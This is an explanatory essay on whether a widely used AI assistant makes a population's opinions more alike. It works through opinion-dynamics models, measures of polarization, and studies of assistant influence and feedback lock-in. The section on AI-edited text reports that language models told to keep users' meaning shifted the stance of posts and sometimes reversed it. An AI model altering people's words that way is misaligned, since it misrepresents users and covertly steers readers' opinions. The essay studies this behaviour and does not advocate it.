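# Does a Single Dominant AI Assistant Make a Population's Values More Alike?

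## What the question means and how opinion change is modelled

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language. An assistant is dominant when a large share of a population consults it, which makes it a common source for people who never meet. Researchers disagree about how a dominant assistant affects the variety of opinion in a society. Many of them worry about homogenization, in which views across a population become more alike.

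Suppose a nurse, a retired farmer and a student each ask the same assistant whether doctors should be allowed to help a terminally ill patient die, as do half a million other people that month. The nurse is against it, the student is in favour and the farmer is undecided. The assistant sets out arguments on both sides and leans slightly towards "yes, with safeguards". If all three end the week a little nearer to that position, their views have converged even though they never talked to each other.

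### Wording, facts and values

People in such a case may converge in their wording, their factual beliefs or their values. The nurse may borrow the assistant's phrase about safeguards for a letter that still opposes the law, in which case only her wording has changed. All three may come to hold the same belief about which countries permit the practice and on what conditions. That is a change in factual belief, which most people would call learning if the belief is true. Or the three may come to weigh a patient's choice against the protection of life in a more similar way, which is a change in values. Each of these changes can happen without the others. For example, two people can agree on every fact about assisted dying and still vote on opposite sides.

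Opinion dynamics, the field that studies how views spread through groups, draws part of this distinction. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to a statement whose truth does not depend on anyone. It also notes that researchers often model values and social norms in the same mathematical form as opinions. Using the same formula for a taste in films and a conviction about euthanasia is convenient, but a theorem about opinions applies to values only if values change in the way the formula assumes. Traditional models reduce an opinion to a number or a label and mostly ignore its wording.

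People also keep some views to themselves. In public they may express a milder view than they hold, because of conformity or taboo, or a more extreme one, as an opening bid in a negotiation. An assistant that drafts letters and essays directly affects the views people express. Whether it also changes their private views is an empirical question.

### Measuring how different people are

Put each person's opinion on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support). The commonest summary of the differences is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the opinions:

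σ = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

Here xᵢ is the opinion of person i, x̄ is the average opinion and n is the number of people. The variance is the square of the spread. Consensus means that everyone holds the same opinion, so the spread is zero. Real populations never reach this state, so researchers use the term when opinions are similar enough by some chosen standard. On the 0-to-1 scale, the spread is at most 0.5, which occurs when half the population is at each end. Opinions scattered evenly over the whole scale have a spread of about 0.29.

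Polarization means that a population divides into separate groups of opinion. Some papers use the word for something closer to spread. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, define it as the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion, which is the variance multiplied by the number of people. Polarization in that sense can rise without separate groups forming.

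The spread of opinions does not show whether a population is split into camps. If half the people are at 0.3 and half are at 0.7, everyone is 0.2 away from the average of 0.5, so the spread is 0.2. A single bell-shaped group centred on 0.5 can also have a spread of 0.2, but its opinions are most concentrated in the middle, where the first population has none.

Other measures separate the two. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess a randomly chosen person's opinion: H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of people who hold opinion k. It is zero in a consensus and grows as people spread over more positions. A related measure, 1/Σ pₖ², gives an "effective number of opinions", which political scientists invented to count parties of unequal size. The economists Esteban and Ray proposed a measure that adds up the distances between pairs of people but gives extra weight to large, internally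 uniform groups. One common version, for a scale of length 1, is 4 Σₖₗ pₖ² pₗ |xₖ − xₗ|, where xₖ is the position of opinion k on the scale. It runs from 0 in a consensus to 1 when two equal halves sit at opposite ends. The values below are for opinions in steps of 0.1.

| Measure | Half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | One bell-shaped group around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average distance between two random people | 0.20 | 0.22 |
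| Entropy (bits) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Effective number of opinions | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Esteban–Ray polarization | 0.40 | 0.11 |

If a population went from the bell-shaped distribution to the two camps, its spread would not change, its entropy would fall by two thirds and its polarization would almost quadruple. Someone who reported only the entropy would conclude that the population had homogenized, while someone who reported only the Esteban–Ray measure would conclude that it had polarized. Entropy also ignores the distance between opinions, so a population split between 0.4 and 0.5 has the same entropy as one split between 0 and 1.

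Even consensus is hard to define once people can be neutral. Starnini and colleagues compare a population with 85% against, nobody neutral and 15% in favour with one that has 10% against, 80% neutral and 10% in favour. The first has the larger majority, but disagreements are smaller in the second. They doubt that any single number will ever be enough to measure polarization, and ask researchers to state which aspect they measure. Researchers should also do this when they make claims about AI and diversity of opinion.

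### Averaging, and why it ends in agreement

A model of opinion change represents each person's opinion as a number and gives a rule for how that number changes after the person hears other people's opinions. Applying the rule to everyone repeatedly determines how the population's opinions change over time. Most of the work on shared assistants builds on three such rules, which this section first describes without an assistant.

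The simplest goes back to the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 wanted to measure power inside groups, and to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 wanted a way for experts to merge their probability estimates. In the DeGroot model each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the current ones:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives an example with three people. Ann and Carl each listen half to themselves and half to Bea, while Bea listens equally to all three. If their opinions start at 0.1 (Ann), 0.2 (Bea) and 1.0 (Carl), they move to 0.15, 0.43 and 0.60 after one round and 0.29, 0.39 and 0.52 after two, and eventually approach 0.4. This is lower than the 0.43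 average of the starting opinions because Bea, who is linked to both of the others, started at 0.2 and counts for 3/7 of the outcome, while Ann and Carl count for 2/7 each.

If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, a group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if at least one person influences everyone else, directly or through a chain of others. The sizes of the weights affect where the group ends up and how fast it gets there, but not whether it agrees. The condition about people's own opinions rules out cases such as two people who each fully adopt the other's opinion and so keep swapping opinions forever.

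In this model, if one person never updates and their influence reaches everyone, the whole group ends up with that person's opinion, however little weight each member gives it. If two such people hold different opinions, the group cannot reach consensus, and someone who listens to both equally ends up halfway between them.

Real societies stay divided even though phones, newspapers and long chains of acquaintance connect their members. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, who had found that nearly every model he tried ended in agreement, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, trace much of the field's work over the past two decades to that puzzle. The other two basic models try to explain how disagreement lasts.

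### Opinions with an anchor

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen kept the averaging and gave each person an anchor. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model everyone has an innate opinion s, the opinion they would hold without outside influence, and they return to it in every round. In its simplest form, where everyone hears the population average, the rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − a) sᵢ + a x̄(t)

where a is the peer weight, the share of a person's opinion that comes from other people. If people start from their innate opinions, the average never moves, and each person settles at (1 − a) sᵢ + a s̄, where s̄ is the average innate opinion. Subtract s̄ from that and what remains is (1 − a)(sᵢ − s̄). Everyone's distance from the average shrinks by the same factor, and so does the spread.

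With a peer weight of 0.3, the spread settles at 0.7 of its innate value. In a population that averages 0.5, someone with an innate opinion of 0.2 ends at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29, and someone at 0.8 ends at 0.71. The gap between them narrows from 0.6 to 0.42 and stays there.

This result depends entirely on the fixed anchor. Suppose instead that each person mixed 70% of their *current* opinion with 30% of the average, as in the DeGroot model. The spread would then shrink by a factor of 0.7 every round, to 0.49 of its starting value after two rounds and about 0.03 after ten. With a fixed anchor, the same pull reduces the spread once and then no further. Much of the dispute about assistants is over which model describes people better.

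The full model gives each person their own susceptibility to influence and their own set of contacts. In one appealing reading, each person balances the discomfort of disagreeing with others against the discomfort of departing from their own innate view. The contacts matter because nobody would move if the people at 0.2 listened only to each other and the people at 0.8 did the same. Chitra and Musco ran the model on networks from Twitter and Reddit and let a network administrator adjust who hears whom to reduce disagreement between contacts. Changes to 40% of the total connection strength raised the variance of opinion more than fortyfold. The assumption that everyone hears the average is therefore a strong one, though it suits a common source better than a circle of friends.

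*Opinion Dynamics* (2025), another overview of the field, describes the innate opinion as private and the moving one as expressed. On that reading, a fall in spread to 0.7 means that the opinions people express have moved closer together, while their innate opinions remain as far apart as before. If the influence stopped, the old spread would return. The model takes innate opinions as given, so it cannot show whether a source that people consult from childhood would change them.

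### Listening only to people nearby

People also discount views too far from their own. *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) models this with a rule called bounded confidence, in which each person moves to the average of their own opinion and all others within a threshold ε of it.

Suppose four people hold the opinions 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.2. The people at 0.1 and 0.2 listen only to each other, so both move to 0.15. The other two move to 0.85 in the same way. Each pair now agrees completely, but the gap between the pairs is 0.7, far above the threshold, so no one's opinion changes further. The measures again give different results. The spread barely changes, from 0.354 to 0.350, while the number of distinct opinions halves and the entropy drops from 2 bits to 1.

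A second group, with the same threshold, has five people at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At first each person listens only to their immediate neighbours. The two at the ends move inwards, which brings them within reach of people nearer the centre, and after six rounds all five are at 0.5. The outcome depends on where the gaps between opinions lie. This group began with opinions as extreme as the first group's, but it reached full agreement because people in the middle passed influence along.

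Bounded confidence is much harder to analyse than the other two models because the set of people each person listens to changes as opinions move. Small differences at the start can therefore determine whether a population ends as one group, two, or many. Most results on this model come from computer simulation.

### How well the models fit people

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has the best experimental record of the three. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) put 120 American undergraduates into 30 groups of four and gave each group 15 dilemmas. For each dilemma, the students judged how confident a person should be of success before choosing a risky, high-payoff option over a safer, low-payoff one. They wrote down a private answer from 0 to 100, discussed the dilemma, and wrote down a final answer. Each student then divided 100 points among the four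 members, themselves included, to show whose views had shaped their own. The researchers entered the initial answers and these points into the model, with no further fitting. Predicted and observed final answers correlated at 0.872, and predicted and observed *changes* of answer at 0.811. The second correlation is stronger evidence for the model, because a model in which nobody changes their answer could also do fairly well on the first.

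These correlations are high for social science, but they depend in good part on the students' own reports, after each discussion, of who had influenced them. The experiment shows that anchored averaging predicts opinions roughly correctly when the influence is known, but not that anyone could have known the influence in advance. In a regression on both the initial answer and the model's prediction, the initial answer had a negative coefficient, so people tended to move somewhat further from their starting point than the model predicted. The weights also changed over time, as students who had swayed their group on earlier dilemmas became less open to influence on later ones, whereas the basic model holds openness fixed.

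*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo as saying that no other model of this kind has had a sustained series of tests on human subjects. Friedkin is not a neutral judge, since he is one of the model's inventors, but the claim does suggest that competing models have been tested less. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) reports that researchers have seldom used experimental data directly to test these models or build new ones, partly because it is hard to design an experiment that is both realistic and controlled. Chacoma and Zanette (2015) wrote in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* that without empirical ground, the models remain "mere metaphors" of what they are meant to explain.

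Their own experiment recorded 85 people's answers to 20 questions before and after they learned of other answers. People most often kept their answer, sometimes compromised, and least often adopted the other answer outright. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two parties, while the distance between their answers mattered little, which fits poorly with bounded confidence. Moussaïd and colleagues had already taken confidence into account in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), where 59 people revised answers to general-knowledge questions after seeing another participant's estimate and how sure that participant was. Both studies used questions with numerical answers, and I would not apply their results to opinions about euthanasia without further evidence.

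The evidence for bounded confidence is stronger on political matters. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Balietti and colleagues on wealth redistribution, in which people's opinions moved towards a peer's when they felt close to that peer. Perceived closeness differs from distance on an opinion scale, but the idea is similar.

Some theorists have proposed a stronger force, repulsion, under which people move away from those they dislike or strongly disagree with, which would easily explain divided societies. Takács and colleagues looked for it in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016) and found that people shifted towards the opinions they saw far more than away from them. A 2024 follow-up by Keijzer and others found weak signs of repulsion, but only where strong disagreement and ideological difference coincided.

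Equal averaging leaves a group's mean opinion unchanged, but in British online discussions of immigration that Hobolt and colleagues ran in 2024, people in like-minded groups became more extreme. This is probably because people who lean one way hear new arguments for that side and move further towards it, a process that averaging leaves out. Banisch and Shamon built a model in which people pass on arguments instead of numbers and process them with a bias towards their existing view. They tested it against a survey experiment on six ways of generating electricity. The model came closest to the surveyed opinions when arguments from peers and random, balanced arguments from outside had about equal influence.

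Another difficulty, which better data alone may not solve, is that different models can predict the same change in opinion. Suppose someone mildly opposed to a policy hears a mild argument in favour and becomes a little less opposed. Averaging predicts that shift, and so does a rule under which people move in the direction of whatever argument they hear. One such shift is not enough to tell which rule people follow, although over many rounds averaging brings a population together and the other rule can drive it to the extremes.

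National surveys don't fit any of the simple models neatly. Gestefeld and co-workers found that political opinions on the European Social Survey's 0-to-10 scales often form five peaks: one in the middle, one at each end, and one between the middle and each end. These distributions vary less from year to year than between countries or topics, even though individuals often change their minds. Researchers would have to detect any effect of a shared assistant against this fairly stable background.

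The basic models also lack a participant that talks to everyone at once, adjusts what it says to each listener and learns from the replies. Researchers who add one, or who look for its effects in data, have arrived at four positions. Some expect the assistant to pull people together, towards the position its answers favour. Others expect it to learn its users' views, repeat them back and so lock them in. In other models, a central assistant leaves existing groups divided or even creates new ones. Sceptics think it changes little beyond wording. Some of those who expect convergence welcome it.

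## The view that a shared assistant pulls everyone towards its own position

The argument that an assistant will make people's views more alike depends on the assistant talking to very many people and on no conversation changing what it tells the next person. When a nurse argues with a friend about assisted dying, both may change their views. The assistant may also concede her point, but an hour later its answer to a farmer will lean slightly towards "yes, with safeguards", just as its answer to her did. A model of opinion change would therefore treat the assistant as a neighbour whose opinion is fixed.

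Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024), in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs*, give media outlets and electoral candidates as examples of participants who never update their opinions, and who can win over a whole group in the DeGroot model. The Friedkin–Johnsen model is a tougher test of the argument because people in it have innate opinions, which make them harder to move.

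### Adding a fixed source to the model

Each person now averages three things: their innate opinion, the average opinion of the population, and the assistant's position v.

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − a − b) sᵢ + a x̄(t) + b v

Here a is the peer weight, as before, and b is the assistant weight. To find where opinions settle, take the average of both sides over the whole population. Once the average has stopped changing, x̄ = (1 − a − b) s̄ + a x̄ + b v, which rearranges to

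x̄ = s̄ + [b / (1 − a)] (v − s̄)

The average therefore moves a fraction b/(1 − a) of the way from the innate average to the assistant's position. This fraction is larger than b because the assistant influences people both directly and through their peers.

Subtracting the average from each person's final opinion gives xᵢ − x̄ = (1 − a − b)(sᵢ − s̄), so the spread settles at (1 − a − b) times its innate value. The assistant's position does not appear in this expression, so an extreme assistant and a moderate one reduce the spread equally and differ only in where they take the average. Neither can take people past its own position, because final opinions in this model always lie within the range of the fixed opinions that anchor it, as Wang and colleagues note.

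The formula assumes that everyone hears the population average. This is a mild simplification for a well-mixed population, but not for a society with separate camps. Wang and colleagues show that final opinions on large random networks come close to those on an "expected" network, which replaces each contact with its probability, as long as people with anchors have enough contacts. If every pair of people is equally likely to know each other, everyone on the expected network hears everyone else equally.

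### What the assistant displaces

A person's weights add up to 1, so more weight on the assistant means less on something else. For example, the peer weight might be 0.3, the assistant weight 0.2, the average innate opinion 0.5 and the assistant's position 0.7. Without the assistant, people with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 end at 0.29 and 0.71, as in the earlier example.

Suppose people ask the assistant when they would otherwise have relied on their own convictions. The weight on their innate opinions drops from 0.7 to 0.5, so the spread of final opinions drops to half its innate value. The same two people end at 0.41 and 0.71.

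If they ask the assistant when they would otherwise have asked a friend, the peer weight drops from 0.3 to 0.1 and the weight on innate opinions stays at 0.7. The two people end at 0.33 and 0.75, each about 0.04 higher than without the assistant. The average rises but the spread stays the same, because the population average was already a common source for everyone, and the assistant replaces part of it with another common source.

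This changes if people hear only their own group. For example, two groups might have innate averages of 0.2 and 0.8 and no contact with each other. Without an assistant, each average stays where it is and the gap remains 0.6, however strongly members influence one another. If the assistant takes its weight from peers, each group's average moves 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of the way towards the assistant's position of 0.7, and the gap narrows to about 0.47. The weight that went to like-minded peers, who held each group in place, now goes to a source both groups share. The argument for convergence is therefore strongest for a divided society, as long as both groups consult the same assistant and give it the same weight.

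People might also reduce both of the other weights in proportion, and the table adds that case. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption about newspapers and television.

| Where the assistant's weight of 0.2 comes from | Spread, if everyone hears everyone | Average's move towards the assistant | Gap between two separate groups |
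|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.70 | none | 1.00 |
| Own convictions | 0.50 | 29% | 0.71 |
| Peers | 0.70 | 22% | 0.78 |
| Both, in proportion | 0.56 | 26% | 0.74 |

(The spread and the gap are shares of their innate values.)

What the assistant displaces matters as much as its weight, b. A researcher would need to know what people would have done without the assistant, and whom they would have talked to. Without this, even a researcher who had measured b perfectly would not know whether the spread had fallen by more than a quarter or not at all.

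### Why it matters that the source does not move

Out and colleagues compare a source that never changes its opinion with one that updates its opinion as everyone else does. Suppose 1,000 people have nine contacts each and give their own innate opinion as much weight as one contact. A source whose opinion is 20% above the average gets a fifth of everyone's attention. If the source never changes its opinion, their formula for this kind of network gives a 14% rise in the average opinion. If the source updates, the rise is at most 0.12%.

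The reason is that when influence between any two participants in a network is mutual, people's final opinions add up to the same total as their innate opinions. A newcomer that also updates can add no more than its own opinion to that total, and that addition is spread across 1,000 people. This limit does not apply to a source that never moves, which keeps pulling others towards its position. Real assistants are probably somewhere in between, since a conversation does not change them but retraining can.

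Rival sources weaken the effect. If two sources stand equally far above and below the average, the shift is 2α − 1 times what a single source would produce, where α is the share of people who follow the higher one. With a 60–40 split the shift is a fifth as large, and with equal audiences it is zero. Newspapers and broadcasters often oppose one another, but a dominant assistant may have no rival with a similar reach.

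Influence can also accumulate. Out and colleagues model a series of topics in which people begin each one with the opinions they held at the end of the last. The biased source also moves, always staying ahead of the average, and in the example above it would reach the end of the scale after four topics. That describes a partisan outlet better than an assistant with a settled position, but the idea that people's innate opinions can shift applies to both. If each period's final opinions became the next period's innate opinions in the example of the two separate groups, the gap would shrink to 78% of its previous size each period. It would be under half its original size after three periods and about 8% after ten, whereas without the assistant it would never close. The calculation doesn't show whether convictions about assisted dying shift in this way or stay fixed.

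### Text that an assistant has edited

People also encounter an assistant's opinions without using it, when they read text that others have asked it to polish. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such polishing changes the opinion in the text, then modelled the effects on a social network.

In the study, nine language models turned arguments from the web into social media posts and improved posts that people had written on Twitter. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy, feminism and Donald Trump. The instructions were to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five automatic classifiers scored each text's stance before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the difference between the two scores was the bias.

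All nine models introduced biases, mostly in the same directions. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 moved the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, on the assumption that few users would publish them, but reversals were common. After Gemma's edits, the classifiers scored 61% of the posts against feminism as in favour, but only 0.4% of the posts in favour as against. Another model rewrote a sarcastic post about cracking ice, tagged as a climate hoax, as an earnest call for climate action.

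When the researchers asked each model for a statement on each topic, the opinions it expressed correlated only moderately with its editing bias (r = 0.41), and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. The model's own opinion therefore did not fully explain the bias, and researchers who only asked a model for its views would miss part of the effect.

The size of the biases is uncertain for several reasons. Classifiers rather than human readers scored the texts, and they agreed with human labels on about 87% of the Twitter posts. No real user decided whether to accept an edit. Eight of the nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and most were much smaller than the assistants most people use. The one proprietary model, from OpenAI, reversed 19% of the posts against feminism, far fewer than Gemma, though it too almost never reversed posts in favour (0.9%). However,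 when the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, its biases shifted in the expected directions, which suggests the scores measure something real.

### The "invisible neighbor"

To model the consequences, Tsirtsis and colleagues place the AI system between people on a network. People update as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with a weight λ, called stubbornness, on their innate opinion and 1 − λ on their contacts, but they read their contacts' opinions only after the AI has edited them. In the simplest version, editing turns an opinion x into

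f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. At m = 0.8, each edit moves a post a fifth of the way towards ν.

Substituting this into the averaging rule gives weights of λ on the innate opinion, m(1 − λ) on contacts and (1 − m)(1 − λ) on ν. This is the fixed-source model again, with ν as the assistant's position. The paper calls the AI an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion who influences everybody on the network. The weight on innate opinions is the same as without the AI, so all of the AI's weight is taken from contacts.

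Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that opinions always settle in this version. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the largest distance between anyone's current and final opinion shrinks to at most 0.56 of its size each round, so at most about 6% of it remains after five rounds. They also prove that the direction a person moves depends on how ν compares with the opinions that reach them, so people on opposite sides of ν can move towards each other.

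Their third result compares the final shift in average opinion with the one-off bias, which is the shift that would result from editing everyone's innate opinion once. It holds when everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others:

final shift = [(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))] × one-off bias

With stubbornness of 0.3 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. If the innate average is 0.5 and ν is 0.7, one round of editing moves the average by 0.04, and the network increases that shift to about 0.064. The shift grows because the AI edits a post, the post moves a reader, and the AI then edits what that reader writes.

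The multiplier exceeds 1 only if people give their contacts more weight than their own innate opinions (m(1 − λ) > λ). With stubbornness of 0.7, which corresponds to the peer weight of 0.3 used earlier, the multiplier is about 0.4, so the network dampens the bias. Whether the network amplifies the effect of AI editing therefore depends on how stubborn people are about the topic, which the formula does not determine.

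### Simulations on a real network

The researchers then dropped the simplifying assumptions. They used a network of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million follower links, and estimated the editing function from Gemma's actual edits, which a straight line fits poorly. They gave each simulated user a stubbornness near a chosen average and an innate opinion from one of two clusters, around 0.25 and 0.75. The AI edited every post by a random share of users.

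On abortion, where most users started out opposed, the average opinion moved further towards support as more users adopted the AI. When 60% of users had adopted it, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when the two clusters were nearly equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

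The factor of 8.9 is the maximum over many settings, and it probably requires people who are very easily swayed. In the linear formula, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a factor of 8.9 would need a stubbornness λ of about 0.1, meaning that people give nine tenths of the weight to others. The simulated editing is not linear and may exceed this limit, but the comparison suggests that such large factors apply to topics on which people have few convictions.

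These results show that average opinion moves towards the assistant's position, but they do not by themselves show that people become more alike, because the simulations do not track the spread of opinions. In the linear version, the spread does not change if everyone hears the whole population, but it would fall if the network consisted of separate groups on either side of ν. Editing could also widen the range of opinions that people read, if the assistant turned mild statements on both sides into emphatic ones.

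### An experiment with one central member

No experiment has yet tested these models on a whole society with a shared assistant, but an older study put one person in a position similar to the assistant's. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and paid them more for more accurate answers. Everyone first answered alone, then had two chances to revise their answer, each time after seeing the average answer of their contacts.

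Each group had 40 members. In 13 groups, one randomly chosen member was in contact with the other 39, who saw only that member's answer. In another 13, everyone had four contacts. In eight control groups, members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Participants knew nothing about the shape of their network, and the screen looked the same in both kinds.

Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a dissertation that includes a version of the study, reports that the spread of answers fell by 42% in the groups with a central member, 43% in the groups without one, and 3% in the control groups. The central member affected where the group ended up rather than how much the spread fell. The further that member's first answer was from the group's average, the further the average moved in that direction, with a correlation of 0.92.

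This fits the case in which people give an assistant some of the weight they used to give their peers. People who heard one central participant became no more alike than people who heard a few equals, but their average moved towards the central participant's answer. That participant was chosen at random, so the average could move towards the truth or away from it. When the central participant's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%. Otherwise, it rose by 19%. Later work, including *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, has complicated the findings on accuracy, but not those on how alike people's answers became.

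The central member differed from an assistant in several ways. They revised their own answer after seeing the average of the other 39, and would probably have had more influence if they had kept it fixed. Participants did not know that they were all hearing from the same person, and might have given one stranger's guess less weight if they had known. The questions also had correct answers, and a guess about sweets in a jar is easier to give up than a belief about when life begins.

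The experiment also gives a rough estimate of stubbornness. People whose revised answer fell between their first answer and the one they saw gave their own answer an average weight of 0.63 in the first revision. With that figure as λ and m = 0.8, the multiplier in the formula for AI editing is about 0.5, so the network would roughly halve the bias instead of amplifying it. People are likely to be more stubborn about moral questions than about calories, which would reduce the multiplier further.

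### Can people learn to discount the source?

All the formulas so far keep the weights fixed, but users may change how much weight they give the assistant. A reader who knows a newspaper's politics allows for them, and a user who notices that an assistant always leans the same way on assisted dying could do the same. If everyone fully allowed for the assistant's lean, b would be zero and the assistant would have no effect.

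Some evidence suggests that the weight people give their own answers changes over time. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the average weight rose from 0.63 in the first revision to 0.74 in the second, and the share who did not change their answer at all rose from 19% to 35%. But these figures combine both kinds of network, so they do not show that people had learned to distrust a central source. They may have become settled in their answers.

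Partly discounting the assistant's views weakens its pull but doesn't end it. In the illustration where the assistant takes its weight from peers, suppose people halve its weight to 0.1 and return the other 0.1 to their peers. The average then moves 12.5% of the way towards the assistant instead of 22%. To discount a source fully, people must first notice its lean, which is hard to do within a single conversation. They also can't check advice on euthanasia against later events, which is how a weather forecaster who is often wrong loses credibility. The lean is even harder to notice when the assistant has edited a friend's post, because the reader thinks the opinion is the friend's and weights it accordingly.

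Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a variant with changing weights, in which users became less stubborn as the opinions they read moved away from their own innate ones, and less likely to use the AI as their opinions became more extreme. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias. The shift was larger when extreme opinions reduced AI use more strongly, and smaller when disagreement reduced stubbornness more strongly. This only partly answers the objection, because users in this variant don't learn from experience that the AI is biased.

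Convergence requires the people who disagree most with the assistant to keep listening to it, so uneven discounting is a more serious problem for the argument than a general loss of trust. In the earlier example, the two separate groups are at 0.2 and 0.8, and the assistant is at 0.7. If both groups halve the weight they give the assistant, from 0.2 to 0.1, the gap between them narrows from 0.6 to 0.54. If the group at 0.8 keeps the full weight and the group at 0.2 ignores the assistant, the average weight is the same, but the gap narrows only to 0.58.

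## The view that learning from users locks existing opinions in

The models so far held the assistant's position fixed, but developers keep releasing new versions, trained partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. Some researchers therefore expect assistants to pick up their users' opinions and repeat them back with added authority. People are probably less likely to discount an assistant that already agrees with them. The result could be lock-in, the lasting dominance of a set of beliefs or values that new evidence or argument no longer shifts.

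### The feedback loop step by step

The loop begins when a conversation with the assistant moves the nurse slightly towards "yes, with safeguards". Later she writes a post about assisted dying and gives a thumbs-up to an answer she likes. Developers train the next version on large collections of text that include posts like hers, then adjust it using people's ratings. Its answers therefore reflect opinions that the previous version influenced. When the nurse asks again, the assistant agrees with her, and she becomes surer of her view although she has learned nothing new.

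The fixed-source model needs only a small change to include this. In the earlier example where the assistant's weight comes out of people's own convictions, an assistant at 0.7 moves the average opinion from 0.5 to 0.557. If developers then train the second version to match that average, the new average is only 0.516, because people keep returning to their innate opinions. With a third version trained the same way, it is 0.505. The original lean fades within a few versions, but the spread of opinions stays at half its innate value throughout.

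The outcome is very different if each period's final opinions become the innate opinions of the next, as in the earlier calculation for two separate groups. The average again reaches 0.557 in the first period. The second version, also at 0.557, matches its users' average, so the average stays there while the spread halves every period. Users' opinions therefore converge on a value shifted by the first version's lean, even though no later version leans relative to its users.

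Published models of the loop disagree about which outcome to expect, and much of the disagreement is about what, if anything, people return to.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a population trying to estimate an unknown number, μ. In every round, each person takes a noisy measurement of μ. Each person has an estimate and a degree of certainty in it, called its precision (the inverse of the variance). Someone who correctly combines two independent sources averages their estimates, weighting each by its precision, and adds the two precisions to get the precision of the combined estimate.

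In this model the sources are not independent. The assistant collects everyone's current belief and broadcasts the combination. Each person adds the broadcast to their own measurements as if it were new evidence, although it already includes their earlier belief. The assistant then collects the updated beliefs and counts the same evidence again.

A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to another's stated certainty. A value of 1 means they take it at face value, 0.1 means they count a tenth of it, and 0 means they ignore it.

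| | Assistant's belief | User 1's belief | User 2's belief | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the assistant's belief | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … |
| Weight in user 1's belief | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |
| Weight in user 2's belief | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |

Here λ₁ is how strongly training picks up each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much users trust the assistant. The zeros between users mean they never talk to one another.

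Suppose each of the N − 1 users holds one unit of certainty. The assistant gathers (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each user then takes back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is below 1, old evidence shrinks with each round, new measurements come to dominate, and beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence gains weight exponentially while new measurements add certainty at a steady rate, so the errors in the earliest measurements are never corrected. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the truth is then zero. Their general theorem covers any pattern of trust and sets the threshold where the matrix's largest eigenvalue equals 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each round multiplies old evidence in the long run.

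With one assistant and 100 users (N = 101), trust of 0.1 in each direction gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If trust is 0.12, the product is 1.44, and after ten trips a piece of evidence counts for 38 times its original weight. If trust is 0.09, the product is 0.81, and the same evidence counts for only 12% of its original weight. In the researchers' numerical simulations, runs with a product of 0.9 approached the true value, while every run with a product of 1.1 settled on a wrong one.

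A trust of 0.1 sounds low, and the threshold becomes easier to cross as the population grows. With a million users, a product λ₁λ₂ of about one in a million is enough. But this assumes that trust does not shrink as N grows, and Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that it tends to. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the assistant's certainty reflected the average user instead of the sum of all users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), then (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to count the assistant's certainty at more than face value. The bar is similarly high for a personal assistant that learns from a single user (N = 2), because λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1.

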